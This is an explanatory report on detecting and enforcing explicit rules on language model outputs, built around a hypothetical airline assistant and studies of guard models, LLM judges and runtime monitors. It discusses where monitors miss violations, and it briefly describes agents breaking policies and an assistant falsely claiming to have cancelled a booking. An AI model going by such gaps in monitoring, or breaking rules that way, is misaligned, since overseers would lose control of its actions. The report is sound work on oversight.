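# Can detection systems make language model outputs obey explicit rules?

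## Rules, checkers and enforcement

Companies that put a language model in front of customers, or let one operate software, usually give it written rules, which might cap the length of a reply, ban a certain kind of promise or forbid a type of transaction. Models break such rules some of the time, even when the prompt states them plainly. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, wrote that even the strongest models of the time did not follow instructions reliably. A common remedy is a second piece of software, called a guardrail, that reads each output and compares it with the rule. Whether a guardrail makes the model's outputs obey the rule depends as much on what happens after it finds a violation as on how often it judges correctly. A guardrail that only logs violations does not change what the customer receives, even if it detects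 every one.

### How a model writes and how it acts

A language model takes a stretch of text, called the context, and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the context is "so long and thanks for", and the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the probability that "the" comes next rises to 0.77. The program repeats this process to produce the whole reply, so each token depends on the prompt and the tokens already generated.

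The prompt is the first part of that context. A rule such as "never promise compensation" goes in alongside the customer's complaint and makes some continuations less probable. Instruction tuning, which trains models further on many examples of instructions and answers, makes the effect of a written rule large but doesn't reduce the probability of a violation to zero. If, to use invented numbers, the rule cuts the chance of a promise from one reply in ten to one in a thousand, an assistant that sends 20,000 replies a day will still make about twenty promises a day.

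Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lets users of its programming assistant, Claude Code, write standing instructions in a file that the assistant loads at the start of every session. Its documentation describes these instructions as "context, not enforced configuration". It also says that specific and concise instructions get more consistent results, and that the model may follow either of two conflicting instructions. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* adds that "an instruction is the wrong tool" for something that must never happen. The model will comply most of the time, but it can fail in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it reads contains planted instructions (a prompt injection).

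Models also act through the text they write. The developer supplies a list of tools, such as one that looks up a booking and one that cancels it, and describes the arguments each tool takes. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, called a tool call, that names the tool and fills in the arguments. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything on its own. Most commonly, the developer's application reads the request, runs the operation and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there.

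Ordinary code receives the request before the operation happens and can refuse it. The developer doesn't always get this chance, because some tools, including web search, run on Anthropic's servers. For those tools, the application usually sees the request only after the operation has finished.

### The terms

An explicit rule is a requirement that is stated to the model in words and that an output can satisfy or break. Outputs include tool calls as well as text. An output that breaks a rule is a violation. Unwritten expectations, such as ordinary tact, are not explicit rules, even if customers care about them.

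A checker is anything that tests whether an output follows a rule. Some checkers are a few lines of code. Others are classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, labels text safe or unsafe. A checker can also be an LLM judge, a language model prompted to judge whether the output follows the rule. Products often combine these. *guardscope* (2026), which maps the controls that developers place around AI agents, describes NeMo Guardrails as a toolkit for arranging several checks around a model call, and LlamaFirewall as a bundle that includes a scanner for insecure code and a detector of jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its restrictions).

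A monitor is a checker that runs on a live system. If the same program runs on last month's replies, it is still a checker but not a monitor.

Detection means establishing that an output breaks a rule. Enforcement means changing what the system delivers or does so that the rule holds. *Semantic Integrity Constraints* (Lee, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a way to attach rules to database queries that call language models, uses "enforcement" more broadly, to cover detection followed by recovery. This report treats the two separately because many deployed systems detect violations and do nothing further, and because enforcement can happen without detection. Constrained decoding, for example, removes forbidden tokens from the model's choices while it writes, so there is never a violation to detect.

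### An airline assistant with three rules

The distinctions are easier to see in a hypothetical case. An airline's assistant answers customers in a chat window and has a tool that cancels bookings. Its prompt contains three rules.

- Rule A: Replies have at most 120 words.
- Rule B: Replies never promise compensation.
- Rule C: The assistant never cancels an ineligible booking. A booking is eligible if the customer made it within the last 24 hours, if the airline has cancelled the flight, or if it is in business class.

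Rules B and C resemble rules in current tests of AI agents. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, includes an airline policy with the same three grounds for cancellation as rule C. The policy also allows cancellation when travel insurance covers the customer's reason. The constructed airline omits this fourth ground because the reason comes from the conversation, not the booking. The *τ²-Bench* policy permits compensation in a few cases, such as a certificate worth $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight, whereas rule B forbids any promise of compensation. *EDGEGEN* (2026), a method for generating awkward test cases, lists rules on cancellation and compensation as violated policies in one of its airline examples.

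Anyone can check rule A by counting, using only the text of the reply. Su and colleagues call this kind of requirement a logic constraint, meaning that code can check it, and their experiments suggest leaving the check to code. When they used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, as a judge, it tended to estimate the number of words, and its estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

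Checking Rule B requires judging meaning. "Compensation is not available for weather delays" contains the obvious keyword but complies with the rule. "Don't worry, you won't end up out of pocket" contains no keyword but breaks the rule on most readings. Reasonable people will disagree about whether "I'm sure the airline will want to put this right" breaks it. Su and colleagues call such requirements semantic constraints and concede that the verdict on one depends on who or what is judging.

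For rule C the output is not enough, however carefully anyone reads it. Take an economy booking on a flight that is running to schedule. If the customer asks to cancel 20 hours after buying the ticket, the cancellation is fine; at 30 hours it is a violation. The tool call is the same in both cases, letter for letter. A checker that sees only the call has nothing to go on, while a checker with the booking record needs a few simple comparisons. The policy that Barres and colleagues print warns the agent that the booking system does not check the cancellation conditions itself, which leaves the model as the only safeguard. (If the assistant merely writes "I have cancelled your booking" and makes no call, it has told the customer something false, but it has not broken rule C.)

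*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for these differences. It proves that, for models that can produce any finite string, a guard that catches every violation and never flags a permitted output exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether an output violates the rule.

### What can follow a verdict

Suppose the checker returns "violation". The system around it can do any of the following, apart from the last, which has to happen earlier.

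- Log it. The system records the violation and delivers the output unchanged.
- Alert someone. A member of staff learns of the violation, typically after the customer has read the reply.
- Warn the model. The system adds a note to the context, in the hope that the next output is better.
- Block. The system withholds the reply or refuses to run the tool call. A check that can refuse an action before it takes effect is a gate.
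- Retry. The system discards the output and has the model produce another, often with an explanation of what was wrong.
- Rewrite. A program or a second model edits the output. Presidio, another tool that *guardscope* covers, finds sensitive content in the data that passes to and from tools and redacts it.
- Prevent the violation beforehand. Constrained decoding does this for text. For rule C, the airline could offer the model the cancellation tool only when the booking is eligible.

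Logging, alerting and warning don't enforce rules, but they can still be useful. A log may show the airline that half of its rule B violations come from one badly worded paragraph in the prompt. Rewriting that paragraph will reduce violations the following week, but it won't undo the promises customers have already received. Warnings are the easiest of the three to mistake for enforcement, because the system visibly reacts. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a guardrail framework for single-agent and multi-agent systems, makes the distinction explicit with four possible decisions: allow, give the agent feedback without stopping it, pause until the user approves, or block. When its checkers disagree about an event, it applies the most restrictive decision.

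The pause for approval lets the system block an action until a person agrees, but whether the rule holds then depends on that person. In the airline's chat window, the user is the customer who wants the cancellation, so asking them to confirm would do nothing to enforce rule C. It might help to ask a member of staff who can see the booking record instead.

Blocking enforces a rule against every violation that the checker catches in time. Retrying can fail because the second attempt may break the rule too, so the system needs a plan for when the attempts run out. In the system built by Lee and colleagues, the user chooses what happens after the last failed attempt. CONTINUE passes the faulty result along and flags it, IGNORE drops the faulty record and whatever depends on it, and ABORT cancels the whole query. One constraint in their sample query allows a single retry followed by CONTINUE,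 which will repair some violations and deliver the rest with a flag. Rewriting can also fail, because an edited reply is a new output and may contain a new violation. For instance, the editing model may soften a refusal into a promise.

Prevention enforces a rule without relying on a judgment of the finished output, but it requires someone to express the rule in a form that works before the output exists. Lee and colleagues note that developers can enforce all their constraints after the model has responded, but only some of them during generation.

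### Counting violations and errors

Four rates describe how well this works. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 replies from the airline assistant, judged against rule B. For its rows, we assume that careful people have established which replies really broke the rule.

| | Checker flags the reply | Checker passes the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reply breaks rule B | 40 | 10 |
| Reply keeps rule B | 38 | 912 |

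The violation rate is the share of the model's outputs that break the rule before any enforcement. Here that is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. It depends on the model and its prompt, not on the checker.

The catch rate is the share of violations that the checker flags, 40 out of 50, or 80%. Statisticians call this recall or sensitivity. The false-alarm rate is the share of compliant outputs that the checker flags, 38 out of 950, or 4%. Because compliant outputs outnumber violations nineteen to one, even this low rate makes almost half of the 78 flags wrong.

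The residual violation rate is the share of delivered outputs that still break the rule after enforcement. If the airline blocks every flagged reply, it delivers 922, of which 10 contain a promise, and the residual rate is about 1.1%. If it logs the flags and delivers everything, the residual rate is 5%. The checker is the same in both cases and so is its catch rate. For blocking, with violation rate *v*, catch rate *c* and false-alarm rate *f*, the general formula is

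residual violation rate = *v*(1 − *c*) / [*v*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *v*)(1 − *f*)].

The formula doesn't carry over to retries, which put new outputs into circulation. For an action like a cancellation, "delivered" means carried out.

The invented figures are fairly close to some measured ones. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that one version of Llama Guard flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of acceptable outputs.

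The papers differ in what they mean by a "false positive". The term refers to an output wrongly assigned to the positive class, but either class can be called positive. *What Can Be Enforced?* and Lee and colleagues treat violations as the positive class, so a false positive is a false alarm. Su and colleagues treat compliance as the positive class, so a false positive is a violating output that the checker approved.

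Su and colleagues tested checkers on 391 compliant and 429 violating outputs. Recall here is the share of compliant outputs that a checker approves. Their baseline, GPT-4.1 as an LLM judge, approved 389 of the 391 compliant outputs, a recall of 99.5%. It also approved 347 of the 429 violating ones, so it caught only 19% of violations. Their own checker, which writes code for the constraints that can be checked with code, has a lower recall of 95.4% but caught about 95% of violations. Anyone who mistook recall for the catch rate would wrongly rank the LLM judge above it.

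The paper reports the baseline's false positives as a share of all outputs, which gives 42% (347 of 820). They make up 81% of the violating outputs, which is the figure that matters to someone who wants the rule kept.

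## Deciding whether a rule can be enforced by watching outputs

Some rules can't be enforced by any checker that reads outputs one at a time, even one that never makes a mistake. Computer security researchers worked out which rules these are more than twenty years ago, when they asked which policies a monitor could enforce on an untrusted program by watching it run.

### Monitors that can only stop a program

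*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analysed a simple kind of enforcer that watches a program one step at a time and stops it if the next step would break the policy. The enforcer has no information about future steps or about what the program would have done in other circumstances. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems work this way.

One of his examples is a policy that forbids a program from sending a message after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether a read has happened. It allows every action until the first read, then blocks only sending.

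Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

- Anyone can judge each run of the program on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, no later step can repair it. In symbols, if a partial run *s* breaks the policy, then *s* followed by *t* breaks it too, for every continuation *t*.
- Every run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

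Policies that meet all three are called safety properties, meaning that some definite bad thing never happens. The term is older than the debate about AI safety and has nothing to do with harmful content.

The second condition is needed because the monitor must decide whether to stop a program before seeing the rest of its run. Suppose a partial run breaks the policy, but a later step could still bring it into compliance. If the monitor lets the program continue, it may finish without taking that step, but stopping it may end a run that would have complied. Schneider gives the example of a seller who must provide a service once the customer has paid. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else after payment, but it can't provide the service, and if the seller does nothing, there is no step for the monitor to refuse.

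Even some safety properties can't be enforced, because the monitor must also be able to prevent the bad step. Schneider's example is a policy that nobody waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a breach happens at a definite moment and can't be undone, but a monitor can't prevent the breach because it can't stop time from passing. For the same reason, an airline that wants its assistant to answer every customer within 30 seconds can't enforce this by blocking replies. Developers also lack control over tools that run on the model provider's servers, where their application can usually log a forbidden web search but not prevent it.

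The monitor must also recognise every way of taking the forbidden step. Schneider points out that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the policy fails if it omits one. An airline that watches only the cancellation tool will miss a cancellation that the assistant makes through a general tool for editing bookings.

### Three rules about text

For a language model, a run can be a single reply and the steps can be the pieces of text that make it up. "Never use the word 'refund'" is then a safety property, because once a customer has read the word, nothing later in the reply can undo the violation. But the size of the steps matters. Suppose the rule allows "refundable", and the model writes that word as two tokens, "refund" and "able". A monitor that decides after each token would stop the reply at "refund", even though the reply is permitted. Waiting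 until each word is complete avoids this error.

The rule "end with a disclaimer" is not a safety property. Every partial reply breaks it, because the disclaimer comes only in the last sentence, but almost any partial reply could still be repaired by adding one.

The rule "Treat all customers alike" fails the condition that each run can be judged on its own. Of two customers on the same delayed flight, one might receive an apology and an offer to rebook while the other receives only an apology. Neither reply is wrong by itself, so a checker that reads them separately will pass both. Schneider's comparable example from security is an information flow policy, which limits what an observer can infer about a secret. Whether an output reveals the secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and a single run doesn't show that.

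An auditor can still look for unequal treatment by comparing a month of replies, or by sending the assistant pairs of messages that differ only in the customer's name. This may reveal a pattern, but it doesn't give a monitor a test to apply to the next reply. Schneider notes that mechanisms claiming to prevent information flow enforce a stricter policy, and any system that satisfies it also satisfies the one people want. The airline could similarly require one prewritten text for everybody on a delayed flight, and a monitor could compare each reply with that text. However, the stricter rule would also forbid many harmless replies.

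### Monitors that can edit

Real systems can do more than stop the program. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) treated the monitor as an editor between the program and the outside world. Their truncation automaton can only halt the program, like Schneider's monitor. A suppression automaton can also drop individual steps, and an insertion automaton can also add steps. An edit automaton can do all three.

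They set two requirements for a good enforcer. Soundness means that everything observable from outside obeys the rule. Transparency means that the enforcer preserves the meaning of any run that already obeyed the rule. An enforcer that outputs nothing is sound for most rules but useless. Ligatti and colleagues call enforcement that is sound but not necessarily transparent "conservative".

For a system that blocks whatever its checker flags, soundness means a residual violation rate of zero, and transparency means a false-alarm rate of zero. In the airline example, the invented checker for rule B (no promises of compensation) met neither requirement.

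Which rules an editor can enforce depends on whether it may delay the output. Ligatti and colleagues first required the monitor to work in lockstep, passing on each step of a compliant run before it considers the next. A chat window that shows every word as the model writes it comes close to this. They proved that an edit automaton in lockstep can enforce only safety properties if the program may take any steps in any order and stop anywhere. Under these conditions, a monitor that can drop and add steps can enforce no more properties than one that can only halt the program.

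The disclaimer example shows why. Suppose the customer has so far read only "Your flight is delayed". If the reply ends there, it breaks the rule, so a sound monitor must already have changed something. But if the model was about to write the disclaimer, the monitor has interfered with a reply that would have complied.

This argument assumes the program can stop without notice. In practice, a model produces a marker when it has finished, and the application can read the marker before it closes the reply. Ligatti and colleagues show that a monitor that inserts steps can enforce more rules when the program's possible runs are suitably limited. In one of their examples, every run ends by releasing a resource, and the rule is that the program must have used the resource at least once. The monitor waits for the release and, if the program has not used the resource, inserts a use just before it.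 An application can likewise add the disclaimer, if it is missing, before it closes the reply, although a customer whose connection drops halfway will still not see it.

If the monitor may hold output back, the limit no longer applies. Ligatti and colleagues proved that an edit automaton can then enforce any property of finite runs. It suppresses every step until the run so far obeys the rule, releases what it has suppressed, and starts again. A run that obeys the rule comes out unchanged but late. If a run breaks the rule, the automaton releases only the longest opening stretch that obeys it.

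This strong result depends on generous assumptions. A "property" here is a rule that a program can decide correctly for every run, and nobody has such a program for "never promises compensation". The proof also assumes that an empty output satisfies every rule, so an airline that withholds a bad reply and sends nothing has kept rule B but left the customer without an answer. The result applies only where delay does no harm.

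Waiting for the full text usually takes a few seconds, and it can matter a good deal for rule B. Consider the reply "We will pay you £200 if your flight was more than three hours late. It was not, so no payment is due." A monitor that checks only the first sentence may well flag it as a promise. If the airline considers a promise made as soon as the customer reads it, rule B is a safety property and the monitor can check the reply as it streams. If a later sentence can cancel the promise, the monitor has to wait for the end of the reply. The airline has to decide which interpretation applies before anyone writes the monitor.

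Tool calls are harder to delay. Ligatti and colleagues observe that lockstep is usually the right requirement when an action must return a value before the program can continue. An assistant that looks up a booking needs the result to decide what to do next, so the application has to allow or refuse each call as it comes instead of collecting them all and releasing them together at the end. Refusing calls also can't make a required action happen. If the airline wants every cancellation followed by a confirmation email, the dependable solution is for the application to send the email itself.

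### When detecting an error also supplies the correction

Withholding a bad output is often a poor substitute for delivering a good one, but in some systems a program that can recognise every wrong answer can also provide the right one. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) studies one such design, in which a language model translates a yes-or-no question into a logical formula. A program called a solver determines whether any assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and returns a verdict with a proof that other software can check. The model then puts the verdict into words for the user, but the proof doesn't cover that wording.

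The airline's assistant has a similar final step when a customer asks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation. Suppose ordinary code reads the booking record and returns "ineligible", and the model then writes the answer. The answer may restate the verdict, but it also draws a conclusion about what the customer can do. Huang and Deng's Theorem 1 compares three monitors for this case.

A conclusion monitor compares the conclusion in the reply with the one that follows from the true verdict. It catches every wrong conclusion and raises no false alarms. A verdict monitor checks only whether the reply restates the verdict correctly, so if a booking is ineligible, it passes "Your booking is ineligible, so I can cancel it for you." A consistency monitor has no access to the true verdict and checks only whether the reply's conclusion matches its restatement of the verdict. For the same booking,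 it passes "Your booking is eligible, so I can cancel it for you." Neither of these two monitors can reject the bad reply it passes without also rejecting a correct one, because some correct reply would give it the same pair of values.

By Theorem 2, a perfect monitor exists if and only if a perfect enforcer does, and both exist if and only if a program can compute the right answer from the verdict. Huang and Deng call a monitor "sound" if it raises no false alarms and "complete" if it misses no violations. Ligatti and colleagues call an enforcer "sound" if all its outputs obey the rule. In the proof, *v* is the true verdict, *r*(*v*) is the conclusion that follows from it, and *e* is the conclusion in the reply.

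1. A perfect monitor flags a reply exactly when *e* differs from *r*(*v*). To make that comparison, it must compute *r*(*v*).
2. An enforcer can take this value and deliver it in place of *e*, whatever the model wrote. The delivered conclusion is then always right, and a conclusion that was already right stays the same.
3. In the other direction, a perfect enforcer delivers *r*(*v*) for every reply. Comparing *e* with what the enforcer delivers gives a perfect monitor.

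Step 1 holds even if the monitor gives correct verdicts without explicitly revealing *r*(*v*), because there are only two possible answers. If the monitor is given "yes" and raises no flag, "yes" is right; otherwise, "no" is right. The theorem therefore applies to any perfect monitor of a yes-or-no answer, however it works inside. It also relies on the verdict being correct and the formula capturing the user's question.

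The equivalence doesn't hold for open-ended text. A program can monitor Rule A, the limit of 120 words, perfectly once someone has defined what counts as a word. But flagging a 130-word reply doesn't determine which shorter reply should replace it. Trying out answers until one passes doesn't help much either, because "Hello" would pass at once without answering the customer's question.

Step 3 also fails. An application that replaces every reply with "Please call our service desk" enforces rules A and B perfectly without judging any reply. A monitor that flagged every reply that differed from the application's output would flag nearly all of them. The step works only if the enforcer leaves every compliant reply unchanged, word for word, because then any reply it changes must have been a violation.

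So for ordinary replies, even a perfect checker provides only half of what the airline needs. If the application holds replies back, the checker can ensure that no violation reaches a customer, but something else has to write the acceptable reply.

### When the checker lacks the facts

Ligatti and colleagues list policies that depend on information hidden from the monitor among the cases their results don't cover. Rule C, which forbids cancelling an ineligible booking, is such a policy when the checker reads only the tool call. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, tested how often agents break such rules and how much a checker improves when given the missing facts.

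The PhantomPolicy benchmark simulates an office in which an agent handles email and files for a well-meaning user. In one case, the user asks the agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files, "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only managers and HR may see. This restriction doesn't appear in the file's name or in anything the tools return. The benchmark has 60 cases designed to lead to a violation and 60 similar cases in which the action is allowed.

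Wu and Gong ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on all 120 cases and reviewed the 600 resulting records by hand. They changed 32 labels because the agents didn't always do what a case was designed to provoke, which left 304 records with a violation and 296 without. In the risky cases, the models broke the policy 286 times out of 300. When the researchers added the general policies to the prompt, but still withheld the facts about particular files and people, violations in those cases fell to 122, which is still about two in five.

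The researchers then compared two checkers on the original records. One looked for patterns in the visible content, such as sums of money and words like "salary". The other, Sentinel, had access to a database of the people, documents and restrictions in the simulated office. Sentinel treats each tool call as a proposed change to this database. It applies the change to a temporary copy and tests the result against seven conditions. One condition, for instance, is that personnel documents reach only people with a suitable role. Sentinel then allows the call, blocks it or asks for clarification. The comparison counts a violation as caught only if the checker blocks the call.

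| | Content checker | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 122 of 304 (40%) | 267 of 304 (88%) |
| False alarms | 5 of 296 | 5 of 295 |
| Overall accuracy | 68.8% | 93.0% |

The two systems raise false alarms equally rarely, so the whole difference between them is in missed violations. The content checker misses 182 and Sentinel misses 37. The hidden facts don't explain the whole gap, because the content checker is only a short list of patterns, and Wu and Gong warn against treating it as a stand-in for commercial products. They also wrote both the cases and Sentinel's conditions, and gave Sentinel a complete database, which no real company has. They present Sentinel's score as evidence that detection is feasible.

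A further experiment better isolates the effect of the facts by keeping Sentinel's conditions fixed and removing entries from its database. With the full database, Sentinel caught every violation in this test, so the results aren't directly comparable with the 88% above. With half the entries removed, it caught 52% on average over 50 random removals. With none left, it caught 20%, using only information about the session. When the researchers kept all the entries but deleted the labels that separate internal people and documents from external ones, it caught 40%, because the information needed to evaluate the conditions was missing.

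Wu and Gong also tested whether the timing of the check matters. They ran Sentinel on finished records and again in a simulation that checked each call before it took effect, and the decisions were identical across 2,975 tool calls. They had to be identical if the software worked as intended, because Sentinel's decision depends only on the call, its arguments and the state of the session, and involves no randomness. A company can therefore test a checker of this type on its logs and expect the same verdict on the same call in live use.

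In other cases, checking calls later can give different results from checking them live, for two reasons. First, the later check must use the facts as they stood at the time of the call. If the airline audits cancellations at midnight and calculates the age of each booking from midnight, it will flag some that the assistant cancelled within 24 hours of booking. Second, when a live system refuses a call, the agent may try another way to complete the task, which a recording of an agent that was never refused can't show.

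### What rules A, B and C require

The airline's three rules need quite different checkers.

| | Rule A: at most 120 words | Rule B: no promise of compensation | Rule C: no cancellation of an ineligible booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker needs | The text and a definition of "word" | The text, often the conversation, and a judgment of meaning | The tool call and the booking record at that moment |
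| When it can decide | At the 121st word | At the end of the reply, if later sentences can cancel a promise | Before the call runs |
| Can a program compute the right outcome? | No, only whether a reply is too long | No | Yes, allow or refuse |

Rule A, the 120-word limit, is the easiest to detect, and a monitor can enforce it on a stream by cutting the reply off after 120 words. This method is sound, and it is transparent because it leaves replies within the limit unchanged, but it may end a reply mid-sentence. Constrained decoding can impose the same limit, but it also has difficulty ending the reply properly.

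For rule B, holding the reply back lets the checker read all of it but doesn't help the checker judge what counts as a promise. The airline should expect missed violations and false alarms, and it needs to measure both.

Of the three rules, Huang and Deng's equivalence holds only for Rule C, and only when the checker has the booking record. The output alone doesn't show whether the rule was broken. With the record, the code that detects an ineligible cancellation also determines the right decision, so a gate that reads the booking database can enforce the rule.

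The airline can run all three checkers side by side. Schneider showed that monitors which only halt a program can run together and enforce all their policies at once. Monitors that edit are harder to combine. If one adds a 15-word disclaimer to a 110-word reply, the result breaks rule A, so the airline has to check the word count after adding the disclaimer.

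## Turning a written rule into a check

The airline needs a checker to enforce each of its three rules. It can write a program, prompt a general-purpose language model to judge outputs, use a guard model trained to read a customer's own policy, or combine these methods. Any of them can misjudge an output. A checker can also apply a standard that differs from the airline's written rule, which is harder to notice because the checker appears to work.

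### Programs

A program works well for checking rule A (at most 120 words) and rule C (no cancellation of an ineligible booking). Once written, it takes almost no compute to run and always gives the same verdict on the same input. Its errors also repeat. If the code reads booking times in the wrong time zone, it will misjudge bookings close to the 24-hour limit every day until someone fixes it.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing such checks on an agent's actions. Each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. AgentSpec treats the rule as violated when the trigger occurs and all the conditions hold. In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to their son Bob, but the agent might pay a different Bob. The trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to pause until the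 user approves. Other possible responses are stopping the agent, running a predefined action, or having the model reconsider.

In this language, rule C would have the cancellation tool as its trigger, "booking is not eligible" as its condition and "stop" as its response. A manager could read and approve that. But the condition is only the name of a Python function, and the difficult decisions are inside the function. If a customer flies out in business class and returns in economy, for example, the programmer has to decide whether the booking is "in business class", and the rule doesn't show that decision.

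Checking a rule adds little time to an agent's task. Wang and colleagues measured about 1.4 milliseconds to load a rule and one to three milliseconds to test its conditions, while the agents took 10 to 25 seconds per task.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge can apply rule B (no promise of compensation) as written, but each check requires an extra model call. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured the added time on the airline tasks of τ²-Bench, using a judge that read the conversation before every change to a booking. The judge made 347 calls over 250 simulated conversations, and the average conversation took 37.1 seconds, compared with 21.3 seconds when a program checked the same kind of action. The program took about three microseconds per decision. The agent's success at its tasks did not differ significantly between the two.

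Judges also make mistakes about plain facts. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sample of 160 tool calls, with the relevant policy clauses and the conversation so far, and compared its verdicts with those of a program. The two disagreed on 77 calls. For 30 of these, the transcript showed that the judge was wrong. In four cases it said a booking made 23 hours earlier was too old for the 24-hour cancellation window, which is the comparison rule C requires. The program missed three violations, and most of the other disagreements came from an ambiguous clause about customer confirmation. The researchers deliberately included many violations in the sample, so these counts don't give an error rate for ordinary traffic, but they do suggest that the airline should leave rule C to code.

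### Guard models that read a policy

The first guard models sorted text into fixed categories of harm. Rule B fits none of them, because a promise of compensation is generally harmless and only this airline forbids it. Newer guard models also take the user's own rules as input. *DynaGuard* (2025) introduced one family of these models, along with DynaBench, a test set of user-defined rules.

In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained guard models to judge whole records of an agent's work, including tool calls and their results. Each model receives a policy of 1 to 100 rules, writes a short explanation, and lists the rules the agent broke. The training data include pairs in which the agent does the same thing under different policies, so a model can't score well just by learning that some actions look suspicious. The largest model has 8 billion parameters and can run on a single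 data-centre GPU.

The researchers compared their models with others on DynaBench and on their own test set, AdaptiveSafety. The table gives catch rates and false-alarm rates, the latter calculated from the published precision and recall. Qwen3Guard is a guard model that receives the policy but answers in its fixed categories. Jev is a hosted model that returns a probability for each rule, and GPT-5.2 is a general-purpose model used as a judge.

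| Model | AdaptiveSafety: catch rate | AdaptiveSafety: false alarms | DynaBench: catch rate | DynaBench: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 26% | 8% | 2% | 0% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 73% | 45% | 69% | 9% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 82% | 3% | 75% | 21% |
| Jev | 88% | 23% | 72% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94% | 42% | 75% | 9% |

Each specialised guard model raises far fewer false alarms on the test set its developers built than on the other. AdaGuard-8B wrongly flags 3% of compliant records on AdaptiveSafety and 21% on DynaBench, while DynaGuard-8B wrongly flags 9% on DynaBench and 45% on AdaptiveSafety. GPT-5.2's developers built neither test set, but its false-alarm rate varies almost as much between them. A published accuracy figure is therefore weak evidence of how a guard model would handle rule B in an airline's conversations.

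*Jev-Guard* (2026) describes another guard model for agent actions, whose performance varied similarly between tasks. On a test of software vulnerabilities, the model was 96.86% accurate for single functions and 50.00% accurate for pairs of functions. A full review took about 240 milliseconds on one data-centre GPU, which is far slower than a program but fast enough for a chat window.

For rule B, a guard model is a reasonable alternative to a general-purpose judge, especially if the airline wants to keep customer data on its own machines. A guard model could also judge rule C if the record includes the booking details, but a program is more reliable and uses less compute.

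### Combining code and judges

An instruction often mixes requirements that code can check with requirements that need judgment. NSVIF, the checker that Su and colleagues built, separates them automatically. Suppose the airline's instruction is "Write at most 120 words, don't promise compensation, and if you mention a delay, include the link to the claims page." NSVIF would process a reply in four steps:

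1. **Extract the constraints.** A language model lists the requirements, summarises each in a sentence, and writes a logical formula that connects them. Here the formula says that the reply is short enough, that it makes no promise, and that if it mentions a delay then it contains the link.
2. **Classify each constraint.** The model labels the length and the link as logic constraints, and the promise and the mention of a delay as semantic ones.
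3. **Build and run the checks.** For a logic constraint the model writes a Python program, and for a semantic constraint it writes a short prompt for an LLM judge. If a program crashes, the model gets three attempts to repair it by default, after which a judge takes over.
4. **Combine the verdicts.** A solver works out whether the whole formula holds. NSVIF then reports the verdict and names any violated constraint, which can also help a model correct its reply.

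Su and colleagues tested NSVIF on 820 outputs from English writing tasks with two to ten constraints each. They limited the semantic constraints to topic and tone because people disagree about those least, so the test was easier in this respect than rule B would be. The next table compares NSVIF with four other checkers, all using GPT-4.1.

| Checker | Violating outputs passed (of 429) | Compliant outputs rejected (of 391) |
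|---|---|---|
| Plain LLM judge | 347 (81%) | 2 (0.5%) |
| Judge with an automatically optimised prompt | 41 (10%) | 173 (44%) |
| Judge that debates in three roles | 117 (27%) | 60 (15%) |
| NSVIF with judges in place of code | 81 (19%) | 49 (13%) |
| NSVIF | 23 (5%) | 18 (5%) |

The optimised prompt cut missed violations from 81% to 10%, but it also made the judge reject more compliant outputs, 44% of them in total. The version of NSVIF without code checks still splits the instruction and uses the solver, but a judge decides whether each constraint is met, including word counts. Adding code checks reduced missed violations from 81 to 23 and false alarms from 49 to 18.

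The plain judge's 81% partly reflects the choice of model. Judging from its scores, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, passed only about 12% of the violating outputs as a plain judge, though it rejected about 29% of the compliant ones. All the models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and current models are considerably stronger, so a judge built today may do much better than GPT-4.1 did. The result is therefore better evidence for using code to count than for any particular miss rate.

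With the smallest model, GPT-4o-mini, the ranking reversed. NSVIF had an F1 score of 37.3%, against 66.6% for the plain judge. The F1 score, the researchers' main measure, combines precision and recall. GPT-4o-mini found all the constraints in 734 of the 820 instructions, but in 508 it put at least one in the wrong class. It often treated the topic as a logic constraint and then wrote code that searched for a single word, so a text about schools could fail for not containing "education".

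However, the F1 score overstates how well the plain judge did. Compliance is the positive class here, so a checker that approved everything would have an F1 score of about 65%. The plain judge with GPT-4o-mini came close to doing that, passing about 84% of violations. NSVIF made the opposite error and rejected about three quarters of the compliant outputs. NSVIF was still correct slightly more often, 60.4% of the time compared with 54.1%, but neither version would be usable.

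NSVIF's remaining errors with GPT-4.1 are 23 missed violations and 18 false alarms. In all 23 missed violations, the model changed the output while copying it into the checking program, and the changed text satisfied the instruction. Twelve of the false alarms came from wrong judgments about topic or tone, and four arose when code generation failed and a judge took over.

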